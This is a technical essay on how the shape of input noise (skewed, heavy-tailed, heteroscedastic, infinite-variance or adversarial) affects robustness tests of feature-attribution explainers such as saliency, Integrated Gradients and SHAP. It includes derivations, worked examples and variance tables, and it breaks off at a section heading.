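# Testing explanation robustness with non-Gaussian noise: heavy-tailed, heteroscedastic and adversarial perturbations

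## Noise models and the tests that use them

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each input feature contributed to it. The method that computes the scores is called the explainer. There is usually no true attribution to check the scores against, so researchers check for properties that a good explainer should have, such as robustness. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) requires the attribution to stay roughly the same when a small change to the input doesn't change the network's decision. The usual test adds Gaussian noise to the input and measures how much the scores change. Errors in real data often follow a different distribution, and the distribution of the noise can change the test's result.

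### Attributions and explainers

A model might calculate the price of moving freight by multiplying the distance in hundreds of kilometres by the weight in tonnes. Moving 3 tonnes 200 kilometres would then cost 6. How much of the 6 is due to distance, and how much to weight?

| Explainer | Distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 3 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 6 | 6 |
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
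| Integrated Gradients from (2, 0) | 0 | 6 |
| Occlusion, replacing with 0 | 6 | 6 |
| SHAP, absent features set to 0 | 3 | 3 |

These rows are all correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the same product model, with both features equal to 1, to show that explainers can disagree because they measure different things.

Saliency is the derivative of the output with respect to each feature, often without its sign. Here it says that another hundred kilometres would add 3 to the price. Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of the feature. Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline $b$, an input that stands for "nothing there", and averages the gradient along the straight line to the real input $x$:

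$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(b + t(x-b)\big)\,dt .$$

Its scores always add up to the difference between the two predictions, but the individual scores depend on the baseline, as the table shows. Occlusion replaces a feature, or a patch of an image, with a reference value and records the drop in the output.

SHAP comes from cooperative game theory. It adds the features one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the prediction. The exact calculation needs $2^d$ evaluations for $d$ features, so the common version, KernelSHAP, fits a weighted regression to a random sample of feature subsets. LIME also perturbs the input at random. It fits a linear model to the predictions, giving more weight to samples near the original, and uses the coefficients as scores. LIME has no row in the table because its scores depend on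 the weighting and the sampling. Grad-CAM is for image networks. It weights the feature maps of a late convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class score, adds them up and keeps the positive part, which gives a coarse heatmap.

### Perturb, recompute, compare

Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer (2025), in *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI*, write the standard test out as an algorithm. Compute the attribution $e(x)$ for the clean input. Draw $N$ noisy copies of the input, each with independent Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ on every feature. Run the explainer on each copy. Then compute the covariance matrix $\Sigma_e$ of the $N$ attributions and reduce it to one number,

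$$\mathrm{MUE} = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_e)}{m\,\lVert e(x)\rVert_2^2},$$

where $m$ is the number of scores. The trace adds up the variances of the single scores, and the denominator makes explainers with different units comparable. One of their two test cases is Auto MPG, a table of cars from which a small network predicts fuel consumption.

The freight model's saliency scores are (weight, distance), so noise of variance $\sigma^2$ on both inputs gives both scores variance $\sigma^2$, and the MUE is $\sigma^2/13$. If the price were instead a weighted sum of distance and weight, saliency would be the same everywhere, and no input noise, whatever its distribution, could change it. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) uses a linear model as its example of perfect stability.

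Many tests require that the noise not change the prediction. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, compare saliency maps only for noisy images that keep their predicted class. This is sensible, since an attribution ought to change when the decision does, but it changes the distribution of the noise being tested. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, added uniform noise between −0.05 and 0.05 to one image from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and the network misclassified about half the copies. At ±0.06 it misclassified 85%. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.04, only about 25 copies in 1,000 kept the right class. A test that discards the rest uses only 2.5% of its noise samples, and there is no reason to think that those samples still follow a Gaussian distribution.

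LIME and KernelSHAP scores can vary between runs even when the input stays the same. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) therefore re-runs each explainer on unchanged input and uses the spread of scores as a noise floor. The study measured how the score for age changes when numerical features are binned. KernelSHAP's change exceeded the floor in all six conditions, with median ratios from 2.4 to 59. LIME's exceeded it in only two, and without the floor, the changes in the other four would have looked like effects of binning.

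### Measures of change

Variance is the natural measure for theory, but users often care more about which features come out on top. Spearman's rank correlation compares the two orderings. If feature $i$ has rank $R_i$ before the noise and $\tilde R_i$ after it, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i (R_i-\tilde R_i)^2}{d(d^2-1)},$$

which is 1 for identical orderings and −1 for reversed ones. Kendall's $\tau$ is based on the number of pairs of features that swap places. Top-$k$ overlap is simpler still: the share of the $k$ highest-scoring features that the two attributions have in common. *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio* (2026) computes $\tau$ once for all features and once for the top $k$ alone, which is a useful precaution, since features with scores near zero can swap ranks without anyone minding.

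These measures can disagree badly. If the scores 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 become 0.49, 0.50 and 0.01, no score changes by more than 0.01, yet Spearman's $\rho$ falls to 0.5 and the top-1 overlap to zero. If 5, 3 and 1 become 50, 3 and 1, the ranks stay the same but the variance is very large. The second case matters for noise with occasional extreme values, because one extreme draw can dominate a variance but cannot pull a single rank correlation below −1.

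For images, *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) switches from ranks to the structural similarity index, SSIM, because neighbouring pixels belong together. For two maps $A$ and $B$,

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{2\mu_A\mu_B + c_1}{\mu_A^2+\mu_B^2+c_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + c_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+c_2},$$

with $\mu$ for the means, $\sigma^2$ for the variances, $\sigma_{AB}$ for the covariance and two small constants that keep the denominators away from zero. The first factor compares the average levels of the two maps, the second their patterns. Identical maps score 1.

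Relative measures divide the change in the attribution by another change. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) lists three, which divide by the change in the input, the network's internal representation or its output scores. The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion about stability. Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training, which trains a network on worst-case inputs, made saliency maps more stable under Gaussian noise as measured by SSIM. But it worsened their relative output stability, where lower is better, on all three datasets. On small pictures of clothing, for instance, the score rose from 11.03 to 13.12. Part of that rise may come from the denominator, since a network trained to resist perturbations also changes its outputs less.

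### The case for Gaussian noise

Gaussian noise has the advantage of staying Gaussian under linear maps. If the input noise is Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$, and the explainer is close to linear near $x$ with Jacobian $J$ (its matrix of derivatives), then the attribution is approximately Gaussian with covariance $J\Sigma J^\top$. Computing $J$ once therefore gives the attribution's whole approximate distribution at every noise level, without further sampling. The covariance formula holds for any noise with covariance $\Sigma$, but when the noise isn't Gaussian, it usually doesn't determine the shape of the attribution's distribution. Independent Gaussian noise also has a single scale parameter, so two laboratories that report the same $\sigma$ in the same units have used the same noise.

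A further argument comes from information theory. The entropy $h(p) = -\int p\log p$ measures how uncommitted a distribution is. Let $p$ be any density with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and $\varphi$ the Gaussian with the same mean and variance. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two densities is never negative, so

$$0 \le \int p \log\frac{p}{\varphi} = -h(p) - \int p\log\varphi .$$

Since $\log\varphi$ is quadratic, the last integral depends on $p$ only through its variance and equals $-h(\varphi)$. Hence $h(p) \le h(\varphi)$. A tester who knows only the typical size of the errors therefore assumes the least by choosing a Gaussian.

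Finally, by the central limit theorem, the sum of many small independent errors approaches a Gaussian, whatever the distribution of each, as long as none of them dominates. Thermal noise in an amplifier fits these conditions very well because it sums the motion of a vast number of electrons.

The case for Gaussian noise is strong, but each part of it holds only under certain conditions. Closure under linear maps helps only where the explainer is nearly linear. The maximum-entropy argument assumes that only the variance is known, so it doesn't apply if an engineer also knows that a sensor errs mostly upwards. The central limit theorem requires that no single error dominate, and a dead pixel violates that requirement. Chiaburu and colleagues use Gaussian noise throughout but concede that it "does not capture all forms of real-world uncertainty".

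### Other kinds of noise

Skewed noise, such as photon noise in dim light, is asymmetric about its mean. *ConwayNet* (2026) uses a formula from a standard benchmark of image corruptions that replaces a pixel of brightness $x$ with $k/c$, where $k$ is a Poisson count with mean $cx$ and skewness $1/\sqrt{cx}$. With $c = 60$, a mid-grey pixel ($x = 0.5$) receives 30 photons on average, and the noise is nearly symmetric, with skewness 0.18. The skewness rises to 0.82 with $c = 3$, when the average is 1.5 photons.

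The variance of heteroscedastic noise differs between features or depends on the value of the input. Speckle, the grain in radar and ultrasound images, grows with the signal. *HOLE* (2025) models it by multiplying each pixel's value by a Gaussian draw and adding the result to the pixel, so a pixel twice as bright gets four times the noise variance. Photon noise is also heteroscedastic, because $k/c$ has variance $x/c$. A single real source of noise can fall into several classes.

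Heavy-tailed noise produces extreme values far more often than Gaussian noise of the same scale. For example, faulty pixels in a camera may turn fully black or white while the others keep their values. *Clustering and Token Denoising for Faster and More Robust VLMs* (2026) lists this impulse noise, also called salt-and-pepper noise, among the common artefacts of real camera pipelines. The usual measure of tail weight is kurtosis, the fourth central moment divided by the squared variance, which is 3 for a Gaussian. For a mid-grey pixel that turns black or white with probability $\rho$, the kurtosis is $1/\rho$. This gives about 33 at the mildest setting in *ConwayNet*, $\rho = 0.03$; 2.5 at $\rho = 0.40$; and about 1.1 at the harshest setting, $\rho = 0.90$. Severe impulse noise therefore has lighter tails than a Gaussian, at least on a mid-grey pixel, so the name of a corruption does not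 reliably indicate its class.

Structured noise is correlated across features. Examples include errors from blur, image compression, and an instrument whose readings all drift together as it warms up.

The noise model for adversarial perturbations is a set of allowed changes rather than a probability distribution, and the test looks for the worst one. Sarpong and Commey define the usual measure, max-sensitivity, as the largest change in the explanation, $\lVert e(y) - e(x)\rVert$, over all inputs $y$ within a distance $r$ of $x$. Many attacks also require that the prediction stay the same. These perturbations come from someone with a motive, such as a lender who wants to hide how much weight a model puts on an applicant's postcode.

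### Matching the scales

Comparing two kinds of noise requires a decision about when they are equally strong. *HOLE*, which did not make this decision, measured the accuracy of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 images under several corruptions. Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ cut accuracy from 89.5% on clean images to 63.0%, and salt-and-pepper noise on 10% of pixels cut it to 10.0%, the level expected from guessing among ten classes. If $\sigma$ refers to pixel values between 0 and 1, the salt-and-pepper noise had at least two and a half times the variance of the Gaussian noise, so the larger drop does not show that salt-and-pepper noise is more harmful at equal strength.

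Matching by variance removes that objection. It also fits the linear theory, in which the attribution's variance depends on the noise only through its covariance. But it fails for some very heavy-tailed distributions, such as the Cauchy, which have no finite variance. Matching by quantile works for any distribution. The tester sets the scales so that, for instance, the median error size is equal, but has to choose which quantile to match.

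The same nearly linear explainer can look more or less robust to Laplace noise than to Gaussian noise, depending on how the tester matches their scales. Laplace noise is symmetric, with a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. Suppose the Gaussian has variance 1. If the Laplace noise has the same variance, the explainer's attribution variance is the same under both. If the two have the same median absolute error, the Laplace noise has variance 1.89, and the attribution variance is almost twice as large as under Gaussian noise. If the tester instead matches the error size that each exceeds once in a thousand draws, the Laplace noise has variance 0.45, and the attribution variance is less than half as large as under Gaussian noise.

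Matching by norm sets the length of the whole perturbation vector, which is the natural choice when one of the perturbations being compared is adversarial and has a fixed budget. The match depends on which norm is used. Kiourti and colleagues used uniform noise of ±0.05, whose standard deviation of 0.029 is close to the 0.03 of one of their Gaussians. The two have nearly equal Euclidean lengths and produced similar misclassification rates. But the largest single change among the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image is at most 0.05 for the uniform noise and typically about 0.11 for the Gaussian, so matching by largest change would shrink the Gaussian by about half.

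The remaining option is to match noise scales by their effect on the prediction. Scales matched for one network may not be matched for another. In *HOLE*, the chosen Poisson noise reduced ResNet-50 to guessing but lowered a vision transformer's accuracy by only 6.5 percentage points. Kiourti and colleagues nevertheless argue for a criterion that includes the prediction, because a test based on input distance alone cannot separate the explainer's fragility from the network's. They count two inputs as similar only if the inputs and their scores for the predicted class are both close, and they train a separate generative network for each image to produce such inputs. A conventional sensitivity measure ranked Integrated Gradients last on an accurate CIFAR-10 network and fourth on a badly trained one, whereas their measure ranked the explainers in the same order on both. This consistency is an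 advantage, but it does not show that the order is correct, and the generated images follow no noise model that could be compared with a real sensor's errors.

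## How skewed and heavy-tailed noise changes attribution variance

Two kinds of noise with the same variance give a linear explainer the same attribution variance. Real differences therefore appear only where the attribution is nonlinear or discontinuous over the range of the noise, or where the noise has no finite variance. With a limited number of draws, a tester will also see differences that are only sampling error.

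### First-order propagation

Let the noisy input be $x+\delta$, where $\delta$ has mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$. If the explainer is nearly linear around $x$, then

$$e(x+\delta) \approx e(x) + J\delta .$$

The clean attribution $e(x)$ is a constant and adds no variance. The covariance of the rest is the expected value of $J\delta$ times its own transpose, and $J$ is constant too, so it comes out of the expectation:

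$$\mathrm{Cov}(e) \approx \mathbb{E}\big[J\delta\delta^\top J^\top\big] = J\,\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\delta^\top\big]\,J^\top = J\Sigma J^\top .$$

This derivation requires only that $\Sigma$ be finite. Chiaburu and colleagues assume Gaussian noise, but they use the assumption only in their last step, to conclude that $J\delta$ is also Gaussian. The GUM, the standard guide to measurement uncertainty (JCGM, 2008), separates variance from shape in the same way. Conditions are needed to calculate an interval that contains, say, 95% of the results, but not to propagate variances through a linear model.

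In the freight model, gradient times input gives both features the score distance × weight. For the same 3 tonnes and 200 kilometres, each row of $J$ is (3, 2), so independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ gives each score a variance of $13\sigma^2$, or 0.13 when $\sigma = 0.1$. This variance is the same for Gaussian noise and for noise that adds or subtracts exactly 0.1 with equal probability. But the two-valued noise never changes the score by more than 0.51, while about 16% of Gaussian draws do.

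Saliency is a first derivative of the model's output, so its $J$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, studied VarGrad, which scores each pixel by the variance of its saliency under Gaussian noise. They expanded that variance as a series in higher derivatives. The leading term is $\sigma^2$ times the sum of squares of one row of $J$, which is the first-order formula, and the series does not include the model's gradient.

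### Curvature

Suppose now that an attribution score bends as a single input changes:

$$e(x+\delta) = e(x) + a\delta + \tfrac12 b\delta^2 .$$

The variance of a sum is the two variances plus twice the covariance. The covariance of $\delta$ and $\delta^2$ is the third central moment $\mu_3$, and the variance of $\delta^2$ is $\mu_4-\sigma^4$, where $\mu_4$ is the fourth central moment. Hence

$$\mathrm{Var}(e) = a^2\sigma^2 + ab\,\mu_3 + \tfrac14 b^2(\mu_4-\sigma^4).$$

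D'Agostini and Raso (2000), in *Uncertainties due to imperfect knowledge of systematic effects*, derived this formula for measurements in particle physics. Skewness enters through the middle term and kurtosis through the last. With $a = b = \sigma = 1$, six kinds of noise with identical variance give very different results:

| Noise | Skewness | Kurtosis | Attribution variance | First-order share |
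|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss, ±1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Uniform | 0 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 83% |
| Gaussian | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 67% |
| Laplace | 0 | 6 | 2.25 | 44% |
| Exponential, centred | 2 | 9 | 5 | 20% |
| Exponential, mirrored | −2 | 9 | 1 | 100% |

The last column is a special case of a ratio from *An analytic method for sensitivity analysis of complex systems* (2016), which divides the variance computed from the lowest-order contributions by the exact variance. For the mirrored exponential, this ratio is 100% only because the skewness term of −2 and the kurtosis term of +2 cancel, so a ratio of 100% does not by itself show that the linear approximation is good.

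The two exponential rows differ by a factor of five because the slope of this attribution is $1+\delta$. Exponential noise has its long tail on the positive side, where the steep slope amplifies its rare large errors. When the tail is on the negative side, the large errors fall around $\delta=-1$, where the curve is flat. Whether skew raises or lowers the variance depends on the sign of $ab$, which can differ between features and between inputs, so a tester can't predict the effect from knowing only that a sensor's errors are skewed.

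These numbers come from strong curvature. Let $r = b\sigma/a$ be the relative change in slope over one standard deviation of noise, and let $S$ and $K$ be the skewness and kurtosis. The formula becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(e) = a^2\sigma^2\Big(1 + rS + \tfrac14 r^2(K-1)\Big).$$

For example, if a model's output is the square of a feature $v$, gradient times input is $2v^2$ and $r$ is $\sigma/v$, the relative error in the feature. When $r$ is 10%, Gaussian noise raises the variance above its first-order value by only 0.5% and Laplace noise by only 1.25%. Exponential noise raises it by 22%, and mirrored exponential noise lowers it by 18%. The effect of skewness shrinks in proportion to $r$, and the effect of kurtosis in proportion to $r^2$. At low noise levels, skewness therefore matters more than heavy tails, at least when the attribution is smooth.

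The Gaussian formula can be wrong even when the noise is symmetric. The GUM originally allowed its higher-order version of the formula for any symmetric distribution, but JCGM corrected this in 2008 and now requires Gaussian inputs wherever higher-order terms matter. Laplace noise is symmetric, yet its variance in the table is 2.25, 50% higher than the Gaussian's 1.5.

D'Agostini and Raso tested their correction on a quantity that depends on three curved inputs (one Gaussian, one triangular, one uniform) and a Gaussian measurement error. The formula gave a standard deviation of 0.2046, matching a simulation with a million draws. The first-order terms alone would have given 0.200, so the correction raised the standard deviation by about 2%. They treat the kurtosis term as minor because the distributions that interest them have kurtosis around 2 or 3. That is reasonable for their field but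 not for impulse noise. Mild impulse noise on a mid-grey pixel has a kurtosis of about 33, which would make the attribution variance at $r=1$ nine times its first-order value.

First-order propagation fails where an attribution is at a maximum or minimum, because the slope there is zero. D'Agostini and Raso work through the parabola $0.167\,\delta^2$ with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.3. The first-order formula gives a standard deviation of zero, while the second-order formula gives the true value, 0.021, exactly.

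Curvature also shifts the mean attribution over noisy inputs away from the clean attribution by $b\sigma^2/2$, whatever the shape of the noise. JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2025), a committee draft that amends the GUM, adds this shift to the guide's estimate for Gaussian inputs. A robustness score based on the covariance of the noisy attributions, such as the MUE, omits the shift because covariance measures spread around the noisy mean. In the Gaussian row of the table, the variance is 1.5, but the mean squared distance from the clean attribution is 1.75.

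Estimating $a$ and $b$ for a single feature takes three runs of the explainer, at $x-\sigma$, $x$ and $x+\sigma$. The average of the change from $x-\sigma$ to $x$ and the change from $x$ to $x+\sigma$ is $a\sigma$, and half the second change minus the first is $b\sigma^2/2$. Wang and Iyer (2005), in *On Higher Order Corrections for Propagating Uncertainties*, provide a program that finds the derivatives symbolically instead, which suits a short measurement formula better than a network with millions of weights.

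With several independent features there are also mixed terms $h_{jk}\delta_j\delta_k$, where $h_{jk}$ is the mixed second derivative of the score. Each adds $h_{jk}^2\sigma_j^2\sigma_k^2$ to the variance, which doesn't depend on the third or fourth moments of the noise. Gradient times input in the freight model has only this kind of curvature, so its exact variance is $13\sigma^2+\sigma^4$ under any independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, skewed or not. A score's variance is sensitive to the shape of a feature's noise only if the score is curved along that feature.

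Heavier tails do not always increase attribution variance. An attribution that equals $\delta$ between −1 and 1 and is flat beyond that range, as a saturating explainer's might be, has variance 0.52 under Gaussian noise with unit variance but 0.41 under Laplace noise with the same variance. Saturation limits the effect of extreme draws, and the typical Laplace draw is smaller than the typical Gaussian one. The quadratic formula misses this effect because it omits the third derivative $c_3$, which contributes $a c_3\mu_4/3$ to the variance. This term is of the same order in $\sigma$ as the kurtosis term and is negative when the curve flattens out.

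### Kinks

All of this assumes that the attribution has derivatives. Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network is made of linear pieces. The gradient jumps at a kink, where two pieces meet, and so does any attribution that consists of the gradient. Seo and colleagues admit in a footnote that most modern networks are only piecewise differentiable, and defend their series by arguing that networks can approximate smooth functions. That doesn't help at a kink, where the derivatives the series needs don't exist.

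Imagine a carrier that charges 2 per tonne up to 10 tonnes and 5 for each tonne beyond that. The price is continuous, but the saliency of weight jumps from 2 to 5 at 10 tonnes. If a shipment lies a distance $t$ below the kink, the attribution stays put unless the noise exceeds $t$, and then it changes by the full jump $c=3$. With $p$ for the chance of crossing,

$$\mathrm{Var}(e) = p(1-p)\,c^2 .$$

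The shape of the noise enters only through $p$, which the table gives for three kinds of noise with unit variance. One is Student-t noise, a bell-shaped family whose tails get heavier as the degrees of freedom decrease.

| Distance to the kink | Uniform | Gaussian | Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.211 | 0.159 | 0.091 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.023 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.00135 | 0.0069 |
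| 4 | 0 | 0.00003 | 0.0031 |

Student-t noise exceeds three standard deviations in magnitude five times as often as Gaussian noise with the same variance, but Gaussian noise exceeds thresholds below about 2.1 standard deviations more often. A few very large draws account for much of the Student-t variance, so its typical draws are smaller. Half of all Student-t draws lie within 0.44 standard deviations of zero, compared with 0.67 for the Gaussian.

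If weighing errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 tonnes, a shipment of 9.7 tonnes is three standard deviations below the kink at 10 tonnes. Its attribution has a standard deviation of 0.11 under Gaussian errors and 0.25 under Student-t errors. For a shipment of 9.9 tonnes, which is one standard deviation below the kink, the figures are 1.10 and 0.86. Heavy-tailed noise could therefore make attributions vary less than Gaussian noise of equal variance when most inputs in an experiment are close to kinks, and more when the same network is tested on inputs further away.

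Halving the noise moves a kink from two standard deviations away to four, which cuts the chance of crossing it by a factor of about 700 under Gaussian noise but only 6.6 under the Student-t.

If a shipment weighs exactly 10 tonnes, any continuous symmetric noise has an even chance of pushing it over, so the variance is $c^2/4$ whether the typical weighing error is a gram or a hundred kilograms. Skewed noise changes the constant (a centred exponential is positive 37% of the time, which gives $0.23c^2$), but the variance still doesn't depend on the size of the noise. If the shipment is slightly above or below 10 tonnes, the variance stays nearly flat as the noise shrinks until the noise is comparable to $t$, and then falls towards zero. Chiaburu and colleagues measured a broadly similar plateau for gradient-based explainers on handwritten digits.

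First-order propagation is unreliable here. The gradient is constant on either side of the kink, so $J$ and the predicted variance are both zero there. Chiaburu and colleagues give this flatness as the reason they predicted and measured zero variance for saliency on their table of cars. They compute $J$ by moving one feature a small step and dividing the change in the attribution by the step. If the step crosses the tariff's kink, the result is 300 for a step of 0.01 tonnes and could be 3,000 for a step of 0.001, so the predicted variance depends on the step size set in the software. JCGM allows the first-order formula for a non-linear model only if the function is continuously differentiable near the best estimate. Simulation can still estimate the variance, because a jump of finite size always has a finite variance.

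Large networks have many kinks. If jumps of height $h$ are $s$ apart and the noise spans dozens of them, the staircase behaves like a ramp of slope $h/s$, and the first-order formula works again with that slope. The shape of the noise matters most when the noise is small enough to reach only one or two large jumps.

### Infinite moments

The curvature formula contains the fourth moment of the noise, which is not finite for some distributions. A Student-t distribution with $\nu$ degrees of freedom has finite moments only of orders below $\nu$, so with three degrees of freedom its variance is finite but its fourth moment is infinite. A linear explainer then has finite attribution variance, but any quadratic curvature that continues indefinitely makes the variance infinite. At a kink, the variance stays finite because the jump is bounded. It is $p(1-p)c^2$ even for Cauchy noise, the Student-t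 with one degree of freedom, which has neither a mean nor a variance.

The Cauchy and Gaussian distributions both belong to the alpha-stable family. Yuan, Li and Kuruoğlu (2023), in *Robustness Enhancement in Neural Networks with Alpha-Stable Training Noise*, define its symmetric members by the characteristic function $\exp(i\mu t-\gamma|t|^\alpha)$, where $\mu$ is the centre, $\gamma$ sets the dispersion and $\alpha$, between 0 and 2, sets the weight of the tails. The noise is Gaussian at $\alpha=2$ and Cauchy at $\alpha=1$, and its variance is infinite for any $\alpha$ below 2. Engineers have used the family to model switching noise on telephone lines, errors in laser gyroscopes and interference on power lines.

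$J\Sigma J^\top$ is meaningless for such noise because $\Sigma$ doesn't exist, but a linear explainer still obeys a simple law. Characteristic functions of independent variables multiply, so if every feature has dispersion $\gamma$, score $i$ is alpha-stable with dispersion

$$\gamma_i = \gamma\sum_j |J_{ij}|^\alpha .$$

This is the sum of squares for $\alpha=2$ and the sum of absolute values for Cauchy noise ($\alpha=1$). First-order propagation therefore still works when the variance is infinite, if it is applied to scales instead of variances.

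Images usually escape the problem because pixel values have limits. Yuan and colleagues clipped every noisy pixel to the range from 0 to 1, and found that about a third of the pixels hit a limit once $\alpha$ fell below 0.5. Clipped noise has a finite variance whatever its original distribution. They did not clip their time series, which included electrocardiograms, and there the extremes go straight into the network. (Their experiments measured classification accuracy, so they give no direct evidence about attributions.)

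### Sampling error

A simulation always gives a finite sample variance, even when the true variance is infinite. With Cauchy noise and a linear explainer, the sample variance grows roughly in proportion to the number of draws, because a longer run includes larger extremes and the largest draw dominates the sum of squares. Two laboratories with the same model, explainer and noise could publish variances that differ about tenfold because one used ten thousand draws and the other used a thousand. For this reason, JCGM lists a finite mean and variance among the conditions for its Monte Carlo method.

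Where the variance is finite, its estimate can still be poor. For $n$ independent draws, the sample variance has a variance of about $(\mu_4-\sigma^4)/n$, so its relative error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{K-1}{n}} .$$

With $n=1000$, the number of draws behind the histograms of Chiaburu and colleagues, the error is 4.5% for a Gaussian and 8.9% at kurtosis 9. An error of 5% requires 800 draws for a Gaussian and 3,200 at kurtosis 9. The formula doesn't apply when the kurtosis is infinite but the variance is finite, as for the Student-t with three degrees of freedom. The estimate then converges more slowly, and cutting its typical error tenfold takes about a thousand times as many draws, rather than a hundred times as many.

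The $K$ in this formula is the kurtosis of the attribution, which can be very large even when the noise is Gaussian. If the model has a kink three standard deviations from the input, the attribution takes two values, one of which occurs on average once in 740 draws. Its kurtosis is then about 740, and a variance estimate from a thousand draws has a relative error of 86%. In about a quarter of such tests, none of the thousand draws crosses the kink, and the explainer gets a perfect stability score. With Student-t noise of the same variance, about seven of the thousand draws cross the kink on average, and only one test in a thousand has no crossings. Heavy-tailed test noise is therefore better than Gaussian noise for finding distant kinks, even if nobody believes that the real errors are heavy-tailed.

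### Medians and quantile ranges

One remedy is to stop using variances. JCGM notes that an interval with a chosen probability exists even for a Cauchy distribution. The simplest choice is the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the attributions. Dividing it by 1.349 gives the standard deviation if the distribution is Gaussian, so a tester can substitute the scaled range for each standard deviation in the MUE without changing the result in the Gaussian case. With a thousand draws, the interquartile range of a linear explainer's score has a relative error of 3.7% under Gaussian noise and 5.0% under Cauchy noise. The Gaussian figure is worse than the 2.2% of an ordinary standard deviation, but the loss is modest given that the interquartile range converges under both kinds of noise. Medians can also replace means inside an explainer, as in median-SHAP.

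However, the interquartile range can be exactly zero if an attribution jumps in fewer than a quarter of the draws, no matter how large the jump is. For the 9.7-tonne shipment, it is zero under both kinds of noise, so it doesn't show the fivefold difference between them. A wider range, such as the middle 99%, can detect rarer changes but needs more draws. For example, the 99.9th percentile of a thousand draws depends on only one or two of them.

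Another problem with quantile ranges is that, unlike variances, they generally don't add for independent contributions. In *Asymmetric Uncertainties*, D'Agostini gives the example of a skewed triangular distribution with a most probable value of 0.50 and error bars of +0.22 and −0.66. Adding ten such quantities by summing the most probable values and combining the error bars in quadrature gives 5.00 with errors of +0.69 and −2.07. The correct mean and standard deviation of the sum are 1.70 and 1.32. D'Agostini concludes that a report should always include the mean and standard deviation, with details of the shape when the distribution is asymmetric. That seems right for robustness tests as long as the variance exists. When it may not, the report should give the quantile range first and include the number of draws with any sample variance.

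### Do many small errors average out?

Defenders of Gaussian tests can argue that an attribution usually depends on many features, so the central limit theorem will make the result Gaussian even when the noise isn't. D'Agostini and Raso make this argument for measurements, provided no non-Gaussian component dominates.

A short calculation shows when the condition holds. To first order, the change in one score is a weighted sum of errors. Let $w_j$ be the entry of the Jacobian row for feature $j$ times the standard deviation of that feature's noise. If the errors are independent and have the same excess kurtosis $\kappa$ (the kurtosis minus 3), then the excess kurtosis of the sum is

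$$\kappa\,\frac{\sum_j w_j^4}{\big(\sum_j w_j^2\big)^2},$$

because fourth-order cumulants of independent variables add, and each scales with the fourth power of its weight. With 100 equal weights the fraction is 1/100. Laplace noise, which starts with an excess of 3, ends up at 0.03, and nobody could tell the result from a Gaussian without a huge sample. Skewness fades more slowly, by a factor of 10 for 100 equal weights, so the exponential's skewness of 2 falls to 0.2.

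If one of the 100 weights is instead twenty times as large as each of the others, the fraction rises to 0.64, and the Laplace excess falls only from 3 to 1.9. In effect, the score averages over 1.6 features instead of 100. The extreme case is saliency in the freight model, where each row of $J$ has a single non-zero entry. The score for distance equals the weight, so its error equals the error in the weight and has the same skewness and tails.

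Measurements are needed to show which case is typical of trained networks. According to *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026), sparse activation patterns concentrate gradient information in a few noise-sensitive directions. This suggests uneven rows in the Jacobian, but a direction can still mix many pixels, and for saliency the relevant rows consist of second derivatives. The fraction above is easy to compute from any Jacobian and would be useful to publish with a Gaussian test.

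D'Agostini shows that the sum of just two skewed triangular errors looks like a slightly lopsided Gaussian. This supports the defence less than it appears to, because a triangular distribution has a kurtosis of 2.4 and so has no heavy tails to average away.

Averaging over many features may not remove the effect of the noise's shape on variance when the attribution is curved. If a score bends separately along each of 1,000 independent features, each with $a=b=\sigma=1$, their variances add up to 1,500 under Gaussian noise and 2,250 under Laplace noise, the same ratio as for a single feature. The score's distribution is close to Gaussian in both cases, but its variance still depends on the noise. Averaging removes the difference only where the score bends or jumps as a function of the weighted sum itself, as when a hidden unit switches on after adding up many pixels.

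When many independent errors are added together, the far tails of the sum are the last part to become Gaussian. The sum of 100 independent, equally weighted Student-t errors with three degrees of freedom has finite variance, so the central limit theorem applies and the middle of the distribution looks Gaussian. But the chance that the sum exceeds five standard deviations is roughly 2 in 10,000, against 3 in 10 million for a Gaussian, because a single error can be large enough to push it that far. The sum can therefore still cross a kink in the model at that distance. This calculation assumes independence, and errors that rise and fall together average out far less.

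The defence fails outright when the errors have infinite variance, because their sums approach an alpha-stable distribution instead of a Gaussian, as Yuan and colleagues explain with the generalised central limit theorem. By the scale law above, averaging 100 independent errors reduces their scale by a factor of 10 if they are Gaussian, but only by 4.6 if $\alpha=1.5$. The mean of 100 independent Cauchy errors has exactly the same distribution as a single error.

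## Unequal, correlated and worst-case noise of the same total size

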